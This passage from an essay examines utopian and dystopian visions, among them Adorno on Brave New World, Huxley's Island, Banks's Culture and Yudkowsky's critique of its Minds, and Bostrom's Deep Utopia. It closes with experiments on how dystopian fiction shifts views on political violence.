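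Farrell also shows that Huxley gave his readers no rebel they could comfortably follow. When Huxley revised the manuscript, he made Bernard less admirable and John more neurotic. Bernard resents being eight centimetres too short, and John is plainly insane by the end. This is a fair defence of Huxley against the charge that the novel persuades only through the characters who guide the reader. But the dilemma still depends on there being no other options, and a novelist can't establish that by leaving them out.

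### Adorno on happiness and meaning

The German philosopher Theodor Adorno also thought the choice was false, but he didn't think another village would fix it. In *Prisms* (1955), he accused Huxley of treating happiness and meaning as if people could have one only by giving up the other. Huxley shows that the citizens' pleasures are worthless by the standards of traditional culture. He then writes as if happiness itself were worthless, and has John put suffering in its place. But John can't explain what the suffering is for. He once stood against a rock in the burning sun with his arms out, partly to learn what crucifixion was like and partly because he was unhappy. Adorno observes that if unhappiness is the problem, soma is the more reasonable remedy.

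Adorno didn't think the citizens were doing well. He praised Huxley for seeing that a society can implant needs in people, and that the happiness of satisfying them is bad. But he thought a critic could show this without appealing to Shakespeare. When John hates a feely, Lenina asks why he has to go out of his way to spoil things. Adorno interprets her irritation as a sign of doubt, and concludes that her happiness fails by its own standard.

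This is a better argument than John's because it starts from what Lenina feels. But people also get annoyed when a companion grumbles through a film they really are enjoying. And the hard case for Loss is a person who is completely content, which Lenina is not if she has doubts.

Adorno's other main criticism is that Huxley assumes needs never change. In the novel, people who lack nothing still want the sort of trash companies sold in the 1930s. Adorno expected wants to change completely once production served people's needs instead of profit. He scorned the platitude that people wouldn't know what to do with their time if they didn't have to work, which is also Mond's excuse for keeping a third of the population on the land. The modern cash trial gives his view little support, since its recipients took more leisure but didn't spend more time on self-improvement. He could reply that a monthly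 payment leaves the rest of society as it was.

The article *"Mirabile mondo nuovo!" Adorno e Horkheimer lettori di Huxley* explains that Adorno and his colleague Max Horkheimer wanted to turn Huxley's satire against domination, not technology or progress. In terms of the seven features, they would remove caste and the rulers who maintain it but keep the machines, and they would expect most of the horror to disappear.

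Adorno also thought it idle to worry about what would become of people after hunger disappeared while people were still going hungry. That was a reasonable complaint about priorities in 1955, and it still has some force. But anyone who builds a machine capable of ending hunger has to decide what it should do after that.

### *Island*: the same methods with different aims

In *Island* (1962), Huxley expanded his sketch of a sane community into a novel. The people of Pala, a tropical island, have modern medicine, contraception and enough to eat. They take a drug, the moksha-medicine, occasionally and to see more clearly, whereas the Londoners of *Brave New World* take soma every day to stop noticing things. Trained mynah birds fly around calling "Attention!" Teenagers climb a dangerous rock face before they first try the drug, and people with desk jobs also do some physical work. One of the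 main characters has lost her husband in a climbing accident.

The Palanese shape their children's wants deliberately. Mothers stroke a baby as it feeds, bring it into contact with an animal or another person, and murmur "good", so that the child will grow up friendly. Doctors look for children who seem likely to become bullies or tyrants and treat them early, sometimes with pills. This is conditioning, like that in Mond's nursery, but most readers find the scene with the baby charming.

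The Palanese train babies with milk, which is gentler than electric shocks, and their training also leaves the child's options open, as reading to a daughter every night does. A Palanese baby learns not to be afraid of strangers and can decide later which of them to like.

Huxley also manipulates his readers in *Island*, by showing them the society through Will Farnaby, a cynical journalist who arrives planning to help an oil company and gradually comes to admire the place. Because Farnaby starts as a sceptic, his change of mind makes the society look good, much as a rebel makes a society look bad.

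Pala also separates personal development from scientific and industrial progress, which go together in the other stories. Its people grow in attention, courage and kindness throughout their lives, but they limit industry and prefer the sciences of life and mind to physics. Someone who wants humanity to keep discovering things might call Pala partly stagnant, but someone who asks how each islander's life is going would not. Pala has no army, however, and it falls when a neighbouring dictator invades for its oil.

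### The Culture: kind guardians and an open door

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks removed most of the seven features and added superintelligence. The Culture, the civilisation in a series of novels that began with *Consider Phlebas* (1987), has no money and no need for human labour. Its people are good-looking, live for about 400 years in perfect health, and can release drugs from their own glands whenever they like. Artificial superintelligences called Minds run the ships and habitats. The Minds can be sneaky, but anyone may leave, and whole factions have done so.

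Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, calls Banks "the one to beat" among writers of science-fictional utopias. But in *Amputation of Destiny* (2008) he complains that the Minds have taken over as the main characters. He compares them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia books, who is so powerful that the four children hardly affect what happens. People in the Culture who want something ask a Mind, which provides it and never tells them to work it out for themselves, whereas a machine with the whole-life aim would sometimes refuse.

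Yudkowsky then changes the story himself. He asks readers to imagine the Culture with the same technology, health, wealth and freedom but without the Minds, and to say whether they would prefer it. He expects many to say yes. If they object that the rest couldn't exist without the Minds, he answers that they are then treating the Minds as a drawback worth accepting, not as part of what makes the Culture good.

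Banks noticed the problem himself, writing that the Culture could satisfy every desire from within except "the urge not to feel useless", and that it justified its easy life by sending agents to improve other civilisations. *Amputation of Destiny* rejects this solution because the Minds could do this work better and faster. Rescuing people also can't give life a lasting purpose, since the rescuers will eventually run out of people to rescue. Yudkowsky thinks life in the Culture should be good enough to need no justification, and should change if it isn't.

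He suggests keeping superintelligences away from where ordinary people live, or else creating people who don't mind being overshadowed. But this second option brings back manufactured wants. Huxley's Beta children also learn not to envy the "frightfully clever" Alphas.

Yudkowsky would also like people to be able to grow slowly into Minds. A commenter on the essay points out that among six billion people, somebody will want to do it at once. That person would then overshadow everyone else just as the Minds do, unless somebody stopped people from becoming too clever too fast.

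Another commenter defends the Minds as protection, since ambitious people have wrecked many human societies and the Minds prevent anyone from seizing power in the Culture. On this view, they are more like a police force than main characters. This is a good reason to have guardians, but it leaves open how much else they should do, because a Mind could stop a coup and still tell people to do practical work, such as mending boats, themselves.

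Commenters also argued over whether people could remain useful. One thought people would always have something to trade, even if Minds did everything better. Another replied with an example in which a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets a year, and a human can make one of either. Together they can make 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets, while two Minds can make 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets. So if the same resources could support either a human or a second Mind, anyone who cared only about output would choose the Mind. A person may also not feel very needed if they add only one widget to the Mind's 500.

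In Banks's Culture novels, people who want more than an ordinary life can "sublime", or leave for a higher form of existence. One commenter suggests that the Culture stays as it is because the people who disagree with it keep leaving. Its citizens may look unambitious because the ambitious ones have left, so a visitor couldn't tell what comfort does to people by looking at those who remain.

Yudkowsky's complaint also depends on what it means to matter. Hardly anyone has been a main character in history, and most people don't seem to think this ruins their lives. A nurse matters to her patients and her friends. In the Culture, a Mind could look after the patients, but her friends would presumably still want to see her.

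### *Deep Utopia*: purpose without need

Bostrom, who listed permanent stagnation among the existential catastrophes, later wrote *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about what people would do if everything went right. Written as a series of lectures, the book assumes a "solved world", in which technology is mature and politics works well enough for everyone to benefit.

Bostrom distinguishes several kinds of utopia that people often confuse:

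- In a post-scarcity utopia, everyone has plenty.
- In a post-work utopia, machines do all the jobs.
- In a post-instrumental utopia, nobody needs to make an effort for any practical purpose.
- In a plastic utopia, people can also change their own bodies and minds as they please.

Life on the Axiom is close to post-work. Mond's London has some of the technology for a plastic utopia, but only the rulers decide how to use it, and they deliberately keep people working.

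Most people who discuss automation consider only the loss of jobs, which Bostrom calls shallow redundancy. They assume that people without work will still keep fit, learn languages and bring up their children. Under what he calls deep redundancy, those activities lose their practical point as well. A pill could make people as fit as running does, a device could put French into their brains, and a robot might look after a toddler more patiently than any parent. The violinist who wanted to play well could have the skill within days, and would have to ask herself whether she had wanted the skill or the years of learning it.

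Bostrom offers five lines of defence against the fear that such a life would be empty. The simplest is pleasure, which he thinks people underrate. He thinks an enormous increase in enjoyment would be a great good even if nothing else improved, and Pearce would agree. The second is the quality of experience, since people could take pleasure in beauty, understanding or love instead of a bare thrill. The third is activity, since people could do things for their own sake, as they dance without wanting to get anywhere.

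None of these gives people a reason to make an effort. For that, Bostrom suggests artificial purposes, which people adopt in order to have something to strive for. For example, a climber who wants to reach the summit on foot can't use a helicopter. The last defence is the purposes that other people give us. If a man's daughter wants him to write a poem for her wedding, a machine can't do it for him, even though it can write a better poem. Promises, traditions and friendships create many purposes of this kind, which are less contrived than those of a game.

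He also separates boredom as a feeling from boredom as a fact about an activity. Technology could abolish the feeling. John Rawls, an American political philosopher, imagined a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass, and the right drug could make anyone find that fascinating. But the absence of bored feelings wouldn't settle whether the counting was worthwhile, which is the dispute over Loss again.

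The defence that relies on artificial purposes has a weakness, because the climber knows that she made up the rule and may drop it on a cold morning. Bostrom considers having people alter their own desires so that they really want to reach the goal. This resembles the way Mond's officials manufacture other people's wants, but consent makes a large difference, and so does the aim, because the new want leads to effort. Still, an artificial purpose can't replace every real one. The mathematicians who grieved in 2026 could have set themselves problems and promised not to look at the machines' proofs, but they had wanted to find out something that nobody knew.

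*Deep Utopia* makes it much harder to claim that people in a world without need must stop growing. They could spend centuries on harder and harder climbs, though they might not choose to. The book's readers probably like difficult things, so they can easily imagine filling the time.

### What a story can be evidence for

Yudkowsky has also warned against treating fiction as evidence about the future. A forecaster can give one outcome a 30% chance and another 20%, but a novelist has to choose which one happens. A story therefore makes many specific claims, and readers tend to accept them all together. If a plot depends on ten independent details, each with a 50% chance of coming true, the chance that all ten do is about 1 in 1,000. Yudkowsky says people often bring up *The Terminator* as if it were a historical event that might happen again, even though hardly anyone thinks a film is a prophecy.

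He thinks a story's framing does harm even when people reject the story. Someone who asks whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has picked one possibility out of an immense number, with no reason to start there. The same is true of someone who asks whether AI will put us all on the Axiom.

The computer engineer Wei Dai accepts much of this. But in *Fictional Evidence vs Fictional Insight* he argues that a story can give insight even when it gives little evidence. People can't see every consequence of what they know, so a story can help by suggesting a possibility that they hadn't considered and ought to take seriously. One reader objected that, in a sane world, people would get such ideas from serious analysis and not from settings chosen for entertainment. That may be so, but an idea from an entertaining story can still be sound.

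Readers don't have to believe in the planet Wing IV to see from Williamson's story that Sledge's lock against bad people could also keep out good ones. But Forster's story can't show how fast people forget their skills, because that is an empirical question.

Stories may also teach people about themselves. *Learning from counterfactuals* describes how its author learned from fiction that it is all right to pause and think, and says that reactions to imagined catastrophes still inform real decisions. This is the best argument for using the dystopias to examine values. A viewer who is glad when the captain turns his ship towards a ruined planet has learned something about what she values, though perhaps only that she likes brave captains.

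The philosopher Allan Hazlett, writing for Aesthetics for Birds, lists several kinds of knowledge that people can get from fiction, including one that resembles testimony. A novelist can tell readers something true about the real world by relying on shared assumptions about how closely the story resembles it. Readers of a realistic novel set in Victorian London, for example, can learn how people lit their houses. They can't assume that a satire resembles the real world as closely, because satire exaggerates deliberately.

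### Experiments on dystopian fiction

Stories can change people's political judgements even when people know they are fiction. Jones and Paris tested this in three experiments, reported in *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018). For the first, they recruited 272 American adults online. Some read a passage from *The Hunger Games* and watched about 17 minutes of scenes from the films, in which a cruel government forces children to fight to the death and its subjects rebel. Others read and watched parts of *Divergent*, another story of rebellion. A third group answered the questions without reading or watching either.

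Everyone then rated how far various actions are justified if people perceive a government as unjust, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). The next two experiments repeated the *Hunger Games* test on 408 students from 28 colleges and 293 students at one university. Their online appendix gives the average ratings across all three:

| Action | After *The Hunger Games* | With no story |
|---|---|---|
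| Civil disobedience | 73 | 74 |
| Property damage | 34 | 28 |
| Cyber-attacks | 34 | 30 |
| Violent protest | 27 | 21 |
| Armed rebellion | 27 | 20 |

The story raised approval of the violent and destructive actions but not of civil disobedience, which most people already accepted. The scores are average positions on a scale, so a rise of seven points doesn't mean seven more people in every hundred would support a rebellion. Very few participants guessed what the experiments were about. Jones and Paris found no sign that the stories reduced trust in politicians, although many people expect dystopias to make audiences cynical.

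The researchers also showed some students car crashes and fistfights from the *Fast and Furious* films, to test whether any violence would have the same effect. These students were not significantly more willing than the no-story group to justify political violence. But their clips lasted under six minutes and they had no passage to read, so they also spent less time absorbed in a story.

In the last experiment, one group read and watched real news about violent protests in Thailand in 2013 and 2014. In their article for Good Authority, Jones and Paris report that the news had little effect, and conclude that fiction can sometimes be more powerful than fact. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. When violent protest and armed rebellion are taken separately, students who saw *The Hunger Games* scored only five points higher on each than students who saw nothing, and these differences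 could be due to chance. The comparison with the news was also not quite fair, because the government in *The Hunger Games* bombs a hospital, whereas students learned from one of the Thai reports that the prime minister had won an election.

The main result may have a more innocent explanation. The question is about an unjust government but doesn't specify how unjust. People who have just watched soldiers shoot a crowd may picture a worse government than people who have watched nothing, and a worse government justifies a stronger response. If so, the films changed the government people imagined without changing their principles. The same could happen to someone who answers a question about helpful AI just after seeing *WALL-E*.

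Even so, stories don't always have this effect. According to Good Authority, Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young found that films about killer robots don't affect what the general public thinks of autonomous weapons, though they do seem to influence people who watch a lot of science fiction. *The Hunger Games* is also about a government that starves and kills its subjects. An audience that comes away from it readier to fight a tyrant might react to a story about a kind caretaker by wanting either to resist such a caretaker or to have one.
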